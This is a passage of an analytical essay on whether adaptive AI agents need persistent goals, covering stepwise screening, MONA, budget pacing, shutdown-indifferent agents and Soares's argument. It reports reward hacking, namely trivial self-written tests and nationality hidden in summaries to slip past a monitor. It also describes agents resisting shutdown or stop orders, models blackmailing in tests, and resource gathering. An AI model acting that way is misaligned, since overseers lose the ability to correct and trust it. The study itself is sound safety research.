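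Good behaviour also doesn't reveal the reason for it. Suppose two networks settle simulated cases equally cheaply. One works only towards a good settlement in the case at hand. The other is trying to stay in use, and settles cheaply because the company keeps networks that save money. Whatever it takes for a network to have such a goal, the two could make the same moves in every test and differ only when a good settlement would lead to the network's replacement. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish them, because both would keep passing.

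The poker strategy avoids this problem because it can only fold, call or raise, and its table contains only the probability of each move in each situation. The company could also restrict itself to strategies people can read, such as two pages of negotiating instructions for a lawyer. These might cover what to do if the other side lowers its demand, threatens to leave or misses a deadline, but they are unlikely to cover how to answer a particular new expert report. A rival's network could start drafting a reply as soon as the report arrived.

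## Screening one move at a time

The company can also answer the new expert report promptly without putting a network in charge. It gives a model the report, asks for ten possible replies and has a lawyer choose one. This is stepwise screening, which means generating and judging candidates for the next move only, each time a move is due. For the lawsuit, it could work like this:

1. Update a written case file with everything that has happened so far.
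2. Give the file to a model and generate $n$ candidates for the next move.
3. Have a judge compare them. The judge can be a person or a second model.
4. Make the chosen move.
5. Record the response in the file, and discard the other candidates and the model's working.

No process runs between moves, and the company could use a different model every week, yet the seventh move can depend on all six earlier replies. Premise 4 is that only an agent that stays in the task can adapt. That is false wherever there is time to repeat these steps, unless the whole loop counts as an agent.

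### Ten good moves in a row

*Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes choosing among complete attempts at a task from choosing among candidates at each step. The difference can be very large. Suppose a contest takes ten moves and each candidate move is good with probability one-half, independently of the others. A complete sequence is then good throughout once in $2^{10}=1{,}024$ tries. With $n$ candidates for each move, the chance of having at least one good candidate every time is

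$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n\right)^{10}.$$

| Candidates per move | Moves generated in total | Chance of a good candidate at every step | Chance of a good sequence if the same moves form $n$ complete sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

Screening complete sequences would take about 760 of them, or 7,600 moves, to match what stepwise screening achieves with 40 moves. Even this comparison favors complete sequences, because it assumes someone could recognize a good one before the replies arrive.

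### If the judge can recognize a good move

The figures for stepwise screening also depend on the judge always picking a good candidate when there is one. A judge who can't tell good moves from bad chooses at random, so the chance of ten good moves goes back to one in 1,024, however many candidates there are.

Suppose instead that the judge approves every good move but also one bad move in ten, and that the model keeps drafting until the judge approves something. The approved move is good with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.05)$, or about 0.91, and all ten moves are good with probability 0.39. Drafting more candidates can't raise either probability. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the same ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), for programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten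 when they counted the harm from wrong programs that passed.

Stepwise screening also depends on a judge's ability to rank candidates for the same situation, which its overall correlation with reference ratings can overstate. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a language model that scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the top-scoring answer captured 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare them directly raised this figure from 21 to 61 percent.

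Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, tested the method on 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions and a stronger model selected one. The selecting model saw the task, the earlier commands and their results, but not the first model's reasoning about the candidates. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, averaged over two selecting models:

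| Model proposing actions | One candidate | Four candidates | Eight candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 73.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 47.5 | 52.8 | 55.2 |

The agents also needed about 40 to 50 percent fewer turns, partly because the selecting models avoided repeating commands that had already failed. But the models produced 3.6 to 8.7 times as much text in total, and more attempts ran out of time. With eight candidates, the share of Qwen3.6's attempts that hit the eight-hour limit rose from 2.0 to 4.4 percent.

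These gains are useful but much smaller than one might expect from the arithmetic, probably in part because candidates from the same model are not independent. If the model can't come up with the right answer to the expert report, none of a hundred drafts will contain it. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises, or when an opponent is trying to mislead both.

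### Where the foresight sits

The judge should consider a move's later effects as well as its immediate cost. Suppose the company can pay $50,000 for an independent valuation that would lower the eventual settlement by $200,000. A judge who considers only this month's costs will reject it. The same judge would reject most sacrifices in chess, where a player gives up a piece now for a better position later.

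A judge who looks further ahead will approve the valuation, but only by forecasting how the other side will respond to it, what the company will do next and how the case will end. In symbols, the judge should choose the move $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right],$$

where $s$ is the present situation, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate payoff, $s'$ is the situation that follows and $V(s')$ is the expected payoff from there to the end of the contest. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prove that if $V$ is correct for the best possible play, choosing one move at a time in this way is optimal. If $V$ instead describes how an expert would do from each situation, the chosen moves do at least as well as the expert on average.

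The model that generates moves therefore needs no aim beyond the next move, because $V$ contains the long-range aim. If a lawyer is the judge, the aim is the lawyer's, but the judge can also be a machine. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) uses a trained critic to estimate how well a task will turn out after each candidate action, in settings where, as in a lawsuit, nobody can return to an earlier state. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys systems that predict the consequences of a proposed action, sometimes several steps ahead, before deciding whether to carry it out. A letter-writing model with no long-term aim and a critic trained to predict the final settlement could together steer towards a cheap settlement for months.

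A judge who forecasts only part of a contest can do worse than one who makes no forecast. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a chooser who looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one who looks two steps ahead loses 91. The better route happens to look good at first, and the worse one looks good until its last step.

Past records are a poor guide to untried moves, but screening one move at a time lets the judge use everything the opponent has done so far. It also leaves less to forecast as the contest goes on, though it can't make the first move easier to judge.

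### Approval-directed agents

*Approval directed agents*, a 2014 essay on Arbital by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, proposed building agents around a judge's approval instead of a goal. An agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In practice, Hugh rarely rates anything. The hypothetical Hugh can spend hours, helped by assistants and powerful computers, on a decision that Arthur makes in a second.

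Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits how good the decisions are. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good rather than those that are actually good. Christiano suggested that Hugh could avoid this limit by rating smaller decisions, such as which lines of play to examine, so that the whole system could play better than Hugh.

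The rating scale matters too. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur will drive. If Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.999, the detour's expected rating rises to slightly above 0.999, and Arthur will take it. A lawyer judging settlement letters would likewise have to mark down a letter with a small chance of ending the talks, even if it is probably the best one.

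Christiano expected such agents to fail more gently than agents with goals. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will behave carelessly, but will have no reason to work against Hugh. Christiano left open whether an intelligent agent can work this way without pursuing goals internally, for example to predict Hugh's ratings. He thought this was probably the most important question for further research, and suggested that Arthur's internal decisions could also depend on Hugh's approval.

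### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later, so a system can learn to set something up in one step and benefit from it in another. If the reward is flawed, this can lead to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward in a way its developers would not want. MONA credits each action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it led to.

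They compared the two methods in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it tested the same already sorted list ten times and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests that it had not written.
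- **Loan applications.** A model summarized an application without mentioning nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the invented data, cash flow gave the right answer 70 percent of the time and nationality always did. With 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was 0.4. Ordinary training exceeded this, because the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor almost never noticed. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made little difference to its decisions.
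- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. In data that the team released, ordinary training led to this trick 91.5 percent of the time, and MONA with perfect approval never did.

The source of the approval was crucial. In one version of the loan test, the overseer scored each summary by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The hidden signals about nationality came back, even though the training was still short-sighted. This creates a dilemma for stepwise screening, because a judge that simulates the rest of a lawsuit may forecast better than a lawyer but may also favour letters that work for reasons the lawyer would object to or not understand.

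Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step, so developers have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. It will also miss good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Their example is "Move 37", played by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 and preferred better monitoring for those.

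None of the three settings has an opponent. The team also tried a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent it. Instead, the agents bid up to their limits under both methods, so the experiment didn't show whether MONA helps when agents compete.

The perfect approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation of the intended behaviour that no real overseer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from a trained classifier. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, versus 99.9 percent under perfect approval. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that usually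 fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result leaves open whether a trained judge can be both safe and useful.

### Time and the cost of judgement

Stepwise screening has to fit between one move and the next. A lawsuit usually allows days, but in some financial markets rivals react within microseconds. If generating and judging candidates takes one second, a rival that reacts in ten microseconds could move 100,000 times in that time. People can't screen each trade at that speed, though they can still screen a trading rule beforehand.

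Expert judgement is also expensive. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and takes 15 minutes to assess each candidate. Judging ten candidates for each of ten moves would cost $10,000, which is affordable in a $2 million case and the same as judging 100 drafts of a single offer. Judging ten candidates for each of 10,000 small moves would cost $10 million.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, as well as reviewing actions in batches and using AI to help. Lawyers already work partly this way, since they need the client's approval to settle. When machines do the judging, *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes a method that saves computation by sampling several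 candidate actions and uses more only when they differ. This method could miss a mistake that all the candidates share.

### Moves that belong together

A judge can approve every move in a series and still dislike the result. If the company starts by offering $1 million and raises its offer by 10 percent ten times, each increase may look reasonable, but the last offer is about $2.6 million. A limit on the total offer, written in the case file, would prevent this. Other cases are harder to catch, such as Heath's example of a trading system that makes steady small gains while building up exposure to a rare, catastrophic loss.

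One remedy is to train the judge to forecast where an agent's actions are heading before it decides whether they are safe. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in *JANUS*. Across four sets of safety tests, their model improved protection by an average of 15.9 percentage points over existing monitors, and agents completed 5.1 percentage points more of their harmless tasks.

Stepwise screening can also miss moves that are valuable only in combination. Suppose two requests for documents cost 1 each and are worthless separately, but together expose a contradiction worth 10. If the company makes the first request, and $c$ is the chance that it will go on to make the second, the expected gain is

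$$10c-c-1=9c-1.$$

The first request is therefore worth making only if $c$ is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. If the company discards the model's working after the first request, the model has to generate the second one again. If each new candidate has a 1 percent chance of being that request, ten candidates will include it only 9.6 percent of the time, which is below the threshold, so a careful judge should reject the first request.

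The company can solve this by writing "request the second set of documents next" in the case file. The chance $c$ is then close to 1, and the pair of requests is worth about 8. The model still starts afresh at each move, but the plan now stays in the file, where a lawyer can read, change or delete it.

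## State, persistence and open-ended goals told apart

A model that starts afresh at every move can still follow a plan for months if it has a case file. Under premise 4, the model and file together count as an agent that stays in the task, and under premise 5 that agent will have persistent, perhaps open-ended, goals. But a system can have some of the following properties without the others: remembering things during a task, steering towards a target until the task ends, carrying aims into the next task, and having a goal without limits.

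### Four properties and their tests

A system keeps state if it retains information from earlier in a task and uses it later. An observer can test for this by putting the system in the same situation after two different histories and checking whether it acts differently. The answer depends on what counts as the system. The language model in the lawsuit keeps no state between calls, but a system that includes both the model and the case file does.

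A system that steers until the task ends has a goal that lasts as long as the task. The test is to block the system's usual route and see whether it finds another, such as proposing a mediator when the other side stops answering letters. *Agents and Devices* (2018) gives a statistical version of this test, which compares how well instant reactions and the pursuit of a goal each explain a system's movements. Running in circles is easy to explain as a series of instant reactions. When a simulated system moves away from a blue balloon, the method gives no clear target at first, and identifies a green balloon as the target only after the system enters a corridor.

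A system carries aims from one task to the next if it will accept a worse result now for the sake of a later task. An observer can test for this by offering that trade near the end of a task. For example, the company's system could be given the chance to concede $10,000 more than necessary to please a law firm that it will face again next year. A system that aims only at a good result in the current case will refuse.

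An observer can test whether a goal is open-ended by offering the system more time, money or computing power after it has done what people asked. A system told to settle one case for under $2 million has no use for another million after both sides sign, but a system told to make as much money as possible can still use it.

A system that can recognize a test could still mislead the observer. The table applies the four tests to some hard cases.

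| Case | Keeps state | Steers until the task ends | Carries aims to the next task | Open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | At most, whether the heating is on | Yes, but with only one response | No | No, it stops at the set temperature |
| Stored poker strategy | Only the record of the current hand | Only against moves its table covers | No | No |
| Controller that re-plans over a short moving horizon | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Usually not |
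| Language model called afresh with a case file | The model alone doesn't, but the model and file do | Yes, if the file states a target | Only if notes pass from one case to another | Only if the file states one |
| Lawyer engaged for one case | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as building a reputation | Not in the engagement, but perhaps in the lawyer's career |
| Trading program told to grow an account indefinitely | At least its holdings | Yes, if it changes methods when one fails | It has one task that never ends | Yes |

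A thermostat has no time limit, but extra heat doesn't further its goal once the room is warm enough. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. If the boiler breaks, it has no other way to heat the room.

An open-ended goal doesn't require much intelligence. A trading program that buys more of the same fund whenever it has cash will always use extra money, but it may do nothing useful if the fund closes. The lawyer has more lasting aims than most of the machines in the table, but the company still hires lawyers, relying on contracts, professional rules and its power to dismiss them.

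### Planning a few steps at a time

Moving-horizon control shows that a system can steer for a long time without remembering much or planning far ahead. At time $t$, the controller finds the moves $u_t,\dots,u_{t+H-1}$ that minimize the predicted cost over the next $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1}c(x_k,u_k),$$

where $x_k$ is the predicted situation at step $k$ and $c$ is the cost of being in that situation and making that move. The controller carries out only $u_t$. It then measures the new situation and plans the next $H$ steps from there.

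A heating controller that plans six hours ahead can keep a building at 20 degrees all winter by repeatedly replanning. Its goal persists because it uses the same cost function to choose each plan. Deleting its plan every hour wouldn't change what it does, provided the current temperatures are enough for it to make a new one.

Because of its short horizon, the controller rejects investments that take too long to pay off. Suppose flushing the pipes costs $8 now and saves $1 an hour for the next 20 hours. The controller counts at most $6 of savings, so it doesn't flush them. An hour later it repeats the calculation with the same result, and it never collects the $12 profit. Its designers could fix this by planning further ahead or by adding an estimate of the value of the situation at the end of the plan, like the judge's forecast in stepwise screening.

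### Budget pacing

Automatic budget pacing in online advertising adapts to rivals mainly by adjusting one number. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues note in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) that a typical advertiser enters many thousands of auctions a day, and that all the major advertising platforms offer software to manage the budget.

Suppose the highest bidder wins each auction and pays the second-highest bid. Without a budget, an advertiser should bid what the advertisement is worth. With one, every dollar spent now is a dollar less for later auctions. Write $\mu$ for the profit that the advertiser gives up later by spending a dollar now. An advertisement with price $p$ then really costs $(1+\mu)p$, so an advertiser who values it at $v$ should bid

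$$b=\frac{v}{1+\mu}.$$

The right $\mu$ depends on future opportunities and rivals' bids, which the advertiser doesn't know. Balseiro and Gur (2019), in *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, proposed learning it from spending so far. In the version that Gaitonde and colleagues describe, $\mu$ starts at zero and changes after each auction:

$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+\varepsilon(z_t-\rho).$$

Here $z_t$ is the amount just paid, $\rho$ is the total budget divided by the number of auctions, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the adjustment. The program also keeps $\mu$ between zero and a fixed ceiling.

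Suppose an advertiser has $100,000 for a million auctions, so $\rho$ is $0.10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. If $\mu$ is 0.5 and an advertisement is worth $0.60, the program bids $0.40. If the highest rival bid is $0.30, the program wins, pays $0.30 and raises $\mu$ to 0.502. If it loses, it pays nothing and lowers $\mu$ to 0.499. When rivals outbid it more often, it underspends, and $\mu$ falls until its spending recovers.

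The budget also can't run out far too early, whatever the rivals do. Suppose no advertisement is worth more than $1 and the ceiling on $\mu$ is 9. At the ceiling, the highest bid is $0.10, so no payment can push $\mu$ any higher. Since each dollar of overspending raises $\mu$ by 0.01, the program can never be more than $900 ahead of schedule. At worst, the budget runs out about 9,000 auctions before the end.

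Balseiro and Gur prove that pacing becomes optimal over many auctions if rivals' bids are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Gaitonde and colleagues report that, under some technical assumptions, the regret in this case is of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ auctions, or about 1,000 over a million auctions, ignoring constants. Balseiro and Gur also show that if everyone uses pacing in a market with many auctions and competitors, an advertiser gains almost nothing by switching to another strategy, even one with complete information.

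### Where pacing falls short

The guarantee is weaker when rivals can bid in any way. Suppose an advertiser has $50 for 100 auctions, and winning always costs $1. Each of the first 50 advertisements is worth $2. The last 50 are either all worth $4 each or all worth nothing, and the advertiser doesn't know which in advance. If the advertiser spends $x$ dollars in the first half and the later advertisements are worthless, the profit is $x$ dollars out of a possible 50. If they are worth $4 each, the profit is $150-2x$ dollars out of a possible 150. Whatever $x$ is, the advertiser falls at least $33 short in one of the two cases.

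Researchers call this the spend-or-save dilemma, and a persistent agent would face it too. Balseiro and Gur's rule still has the best possible guarantee against arbitrary bids, but it guarantees only a fraction of the best result in hindsight. Gaitonde and colleagues instead compare the program with one that always chooses the multiplier that would make expected spending equal $\rho$. Pacing comes close to this standard if the ideal multiplier doesn't change too much over time.

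A rival could also study the rule and try to exploit it. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) analyses a similar rule, in which the program multiplies each value by a number and adjusts that number directly. The paper compares the rival's winnings with what it could get if the program had time to find its best response to each of the rival's strategies. Over $T$ auctions, the rival can beat this benchmark by at most order $T^{2/3}$, which is about 10,000 for a million auctions, ignoring constants.

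That benchmark already allows for some planning. In a simple game that Fikioris and colleagues use as an example, a player who spends the whole budget in the first sixth of the rounds and then plays a free move earns a third more than any single strategy would. Their result also requires that the program's positive values are never tiny compared with the rival's, which holds, for example, if values come in whole pennies. Without this condition, the rival can gain considerably more. They also show that a rival can exploit another simple learning method, online gradient descent, for a gain that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

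Pacing is not generally the best way to bid when winners pay their own bids, because an advertiser then has another reason to bid below value. Balseiro and Gur left open how to extend their approach to these auctions. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) partly answers this question with a learning method whose best bids resemble pacing in a limiting case.

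The pacing program keeps state, since it needs $\mu$ and the remaining budget. It steers its spending towards a target until the campaign ends. A new campaign starts with $\mu$ at zero, so nothing carries over. The budget and end date also limit the goal. A larger budget would win more auctions, but the program can't do anything to get one. The program is therefore a counterexample to premise 5 if "persistent" means lasting beyond one task. It supports the premise only in the weaker sense that adapting often involves steering towards a target for a while.

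### How bounded tasks can join up

The four properties are harder to separate in more capable systems. Suppose the company keeps one file of lessons for all its cases. In March, a model writes in the file that the company should let a certain law firm win small points, because its goodwill will help in the autumn. In June, a fresh model working on another case reads the note and concedes an extra $10,000. The two calls share no memory except the file, but the system as a whole carries an aim from case to case. The company could prevent this by having a lawyer approve each note that passes between cases, or by starting every case with an empty file, though it would then lose useful lessons.

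A deadline also doesn't stop a system from gathering resources. Suppose a program has to review as many documents as possible in ten days. It can review 100 a day, or spend a day getting access to a second computer and then review 200 a day. With $d$ days left, getting the computer is worthwhile if

$$200(d-1)>100d,$$

which is true whenever more than two days remain. If it starts on the first day, the program reviews 1,800 documents instead of 1,000.

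Limiting the amount of work helps more. If there are only 500 documents, one computer can finish in five days. But if the program's goal is to maximize the chance of finishing on time, a second computer is still useful in case the first one breaks. The program is also more likely to finish on time if nobody switches it off early.

A series of bounded tasks can also add up to an open-ended one. "Gain two points of market share this month" has a clear limit, but if a program repeats that instruction every month, the total expansion has no set limit. An observer who tested only one month's task would miss this.

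In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that systems with bounded goals can together provide every kind of AI service. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) objected that something has to combine the services. To carry out and monitor complex plans, an AI overseer trained to combine services for new tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and probably arbitrarily long tasks of its own. Companies would also have reasons to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice or on how another AI carries it out, the company may end up with one system pursuing a goal like maximizing shareholder value.

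Ngo expected Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about whether such a system could compete with a unified agent. Drexler's list of subjects for further study includes the conditions for avoiding unplanned agent-like behaviour.

### Training for the current episode only

One way to limit a goal is to reward a system only for what happens in the current episode, meaning one run of a task, such as a lawsuit from first letter to settlement. Suppose conceding an extra $10,000 now would save the company $50,000 in later cases. The system's reward would include the $10,000 loss but not the later savings, so training would discourage the concession. MONA, the training method in which an overseer approves each action, applies a similar idea to single steps.

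An episode has a fixed end, unlike a moving horizon. A heating controller that plans six hours ahead always has another six hours to plan for. A system trained on single lawsuits gains less and less from new resources as the case nears its end.

The main objection is that long tasks need long episodes. A system that runs a company's litigation for five years has plenty of time to gather resources and benefit from them. Splitting the work into shorter episodes avoids this, but someone then has to coordinate them, which brings back Ngo's overseer. Ngo described a trade-off in which more powerful services are harder to make safe individually and less powerful ones are harder to combine into something competitive. Rewarding only the current episode also doesn't guarantee that the trained system won't pursue goals beyond it.

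### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a narrower limit, on how much an agent tries to influence the timing of its shutdown. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

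In practice, most actions leave some chance of every length. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent will then compare actions by how well they turn out at each length and ignore how likely each length is. It acts as if it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. The table shows three of Thornley's examples. The payoffs are paperclips in the first pair and dollars in the others. If both lengths have equal weight, the agent chooses the option with the higher sum in the last column.

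| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Payoff if shutdown is early | Payoff if shutdown is late | Average payoff | Sum of the two payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Take a quick profit | 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Invest | 1% | 0 | 3 | 2.97 | 3 |
| Work | 1% | 1 | 101 | 100 | 102 |
| Steal | 99% | 2 | 102 | 3 | 104 |

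An agent that maximized its average payoff would resist shutdown, because resisting makes a long life more likely. Thornley's agent allows shutdown, because resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip however long it lives. It still invests for the long term. Its goal may also be open-ended in amount, since it can aim to make as many paperclips as possible in whatever time it has.

To train such an agent, Thornley suggests giving it less reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Thornley and colleagues found that this worked for simple agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes later tests in which agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

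Thorstad's main objection is that the agent can lose an unlimited amount of performance this way. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 1,000, the agent still chooses the short game half the time and collects about 500 coins on average. Adding coins to the long game makes the loss as large as you like. The last pair in the table shows a related problem, which Thornley acknowledges. The agent steals to gain an extra dollar, although this almost certainly leads to early shutdown and lowers the average payoff from $100 to $3. Thornley replies that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it not to steal.

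Thornley also admits that such an agent may prepare to resist shutdown before it receives some news. For example, it might build a robot that will keep people from shutting the agent down if the news is good, since this raises the agent's expected payoff when shutdown comes late. Thornley expects this to be rare, because building the robot uses resources that the agent could spend on its goal.

In contests, how much an agent's performance suffers from ignoring trajectory length depends on what counts as shutdown. Thornley suggests counting only a specific signal from the people in charge. A robot would then still wait for a gap in the traffic, because being hit by a car would stop it working without counting as shutdown. Similarly, a negotiating agent could try to stop the other side from ending the talks. But it would accept any small gain, even if that made its own company likely to shut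 it down halfway through the case.

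## Whether lasting success requires persistent goals

The budget pacing program adapts throughout a campaign without having a goal that outlasts the campaign, but the only surprises it handles are changes in how fast it spends. A system handling the lawsuit would meet surprises that nobody had listed in advance, such as a witness changing their story or a law firm going bankrupt. Premise 5, which says an agent that stays in a contest will have persistent and perhaps open-ended goals, is most plausible for tasks like the lawsuit.

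### Soares's argument

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, presented the case as almost a tautology. It has five steps:

1. Long tasks in a large and complicated world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed reliably, a system has to get past each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If each obstacle sent it towards a different target, it would seldom reach the one it started with.
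3. A system that behaves like this wants something "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is happening inside it.
4. The target need not be the one that its developers trained it for or asked for.
5. If people then try to correct the system or switch it off, it may treat them as one more obstacle.

People don't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but Soares thinks they might reasonably start talking about its goals if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. The example for the fourth step is human evolution. People came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to help them pass on their genes. Then they invented birth control, which showed that they had never been aiming to pass on their genes.

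### Wanting within a task

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Soares pointed out in an earlier comment, quoted by a defender of the essay, that a biologist can't write down in advance how to respond to every possible experimental result, because the plan would be too big. It is much easier to do the experiment and then think about the actual result. Listing every strategy for even a short negotiation is impossible for the same reason.

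But a commenter asked why people couldn't screen stepwise, by asking the system for the best action each time something happens. Soares had partly anticipated this, arguing that if people can't understand why the system recommends an action, they still depend on it having the right aims. A lawyer judging a model's letters does face this difficulty, but it doesn't show that the model has an aim beyond the next letter.

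The third step depends on how many kinds of obstacle count. Soares granted that a chess program already wants checkmate to some degree, since it heads there however its opponent moves. Another commenter replied that the program would do nothing if someone swapped the pieces or tipped over the board. Either the program wants to win, in which case we can infer little from a system's wants about what it will do outside its game, or it doesn't, in which case a system can plan well without wanting. An agent running a lawsuit would have to cope with far more than a chess program does, including lost documents and unanswered calls, but these obstacles could all still belong to one case.

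Paul Christiano, who had proposed approval-directed agents, made a related objection in the comments. A system good at finding ways to achieve X when asked may be just as good at finding ways to achieve Y. The company could tell the same model to seek a settlement in June and to prepare for trial in July. Christiano thought the usual arguments about AI risk require a stronger claim, that people can't control or test what the system wants. In his view, Soares's essay relied on a weak definition of "wanting" to show that capable systems will have wants, and readers might then draw conclusions that require the stronger definition.

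One defender answered that these are separate questions. A system that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be very safe, but it would still want something, and people could ask how visible and controllable its wants are. Another argued that a system able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have its own goals, and that answering questions was unlikely to be the main one.

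The two sides also disagreed about what to count as the system. A company can pursue a ten-year plan even if each employee mainly wants to satisfy a manager this week. A critic took this as evidence that the parts of a system don't need long-term aims. The other side replied that the company works because people at every level want things. The critic answered that these wants needn't be long-term, and that how dangerous an aim is depends heavily on how long-term it is. The same question about what counts as the system arises when a language model is called afresh with a case file.

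Predictions might have settled some of this disagreement. One commenter gave a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore, and, if that happened, an 85 percent chance that an AI as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. But the commenter didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares's side would accept, and another participant thought such a definition would take substantial scientific progress.

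### When an order to stop becomes an obstacle

Persistence doesn't by itself make an agent resist correction. Suppose an agent could gain $g$, by its own measure, if it successfully ignored an order to stop. Write $p$ for its chance of success and $c$ for how heavily disobedience counts against the gain. Leaving aside any other costs, the agent has a reason to resist only if

$$pg>c.$$

Suppose the company orders its agent to stop in week ten, and the agent estimates a 20 percent chance that ignoring the order would save another $50,000. The expected gain is $10,000, so the agent complies if it treats disobedience as worse than losing $10,000. In this case, the agent has nothing more to gain once both sides have signed. With an open-ended goal, the gain $g$ has no upper limit, so any fixed penalty $c$ for disobedience may eventually be too small.

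The company could also avoid the comparison by ranking obedience above any saving, or by defining the task as "settle this case unless we tell you to stop". An order to stop would then end the task, so even an agent that pursued this goal very persistently would comply.

It is difficult to give an agent that target. Soares expects training to produce a tangle of aims that merely correlate with the intended one during training. An agent might comply during training because compliance served some other aim, and stop complying when it no longer did. The danger in the fifth step therefore comes mostly from the fourth. An argument about what long tasks require doesn't show how often training will go wrong in this way.

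In constructed test scenarios, Anthropic has found models acting on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. Models in earlier tests had engaged in blackmail and corporate espionage, though the company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. These cases are evidence that a model's target can differ from the one it was given, but not that the difference comes from skill at long tasks, since a model could have an unwanted motive in a short task too.

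It is also unclear whether having an aim generally leads an agent to protect it. One commenter on Soares's essay observed that many human desires come and go, much as an apple pie business opens when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. Another replied that the owner probably wants money, status and a secure family, and that these aims last. Both descriptions could fit an agent in a lawsuit. It might drop its plan to question a witness once the plan stopped being useful, but keep seeking a cheap settlement.

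### How short tasks could produce long-term aims

In 2022, Christiano described a different route to persistent goals in a reply to Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who had argued that AI's advantages would lie mainly in short-term tasks. Christiano thought they had considered only one way for AI to get long-term goals, in which people train it for long-term planning because they want to use that ability.

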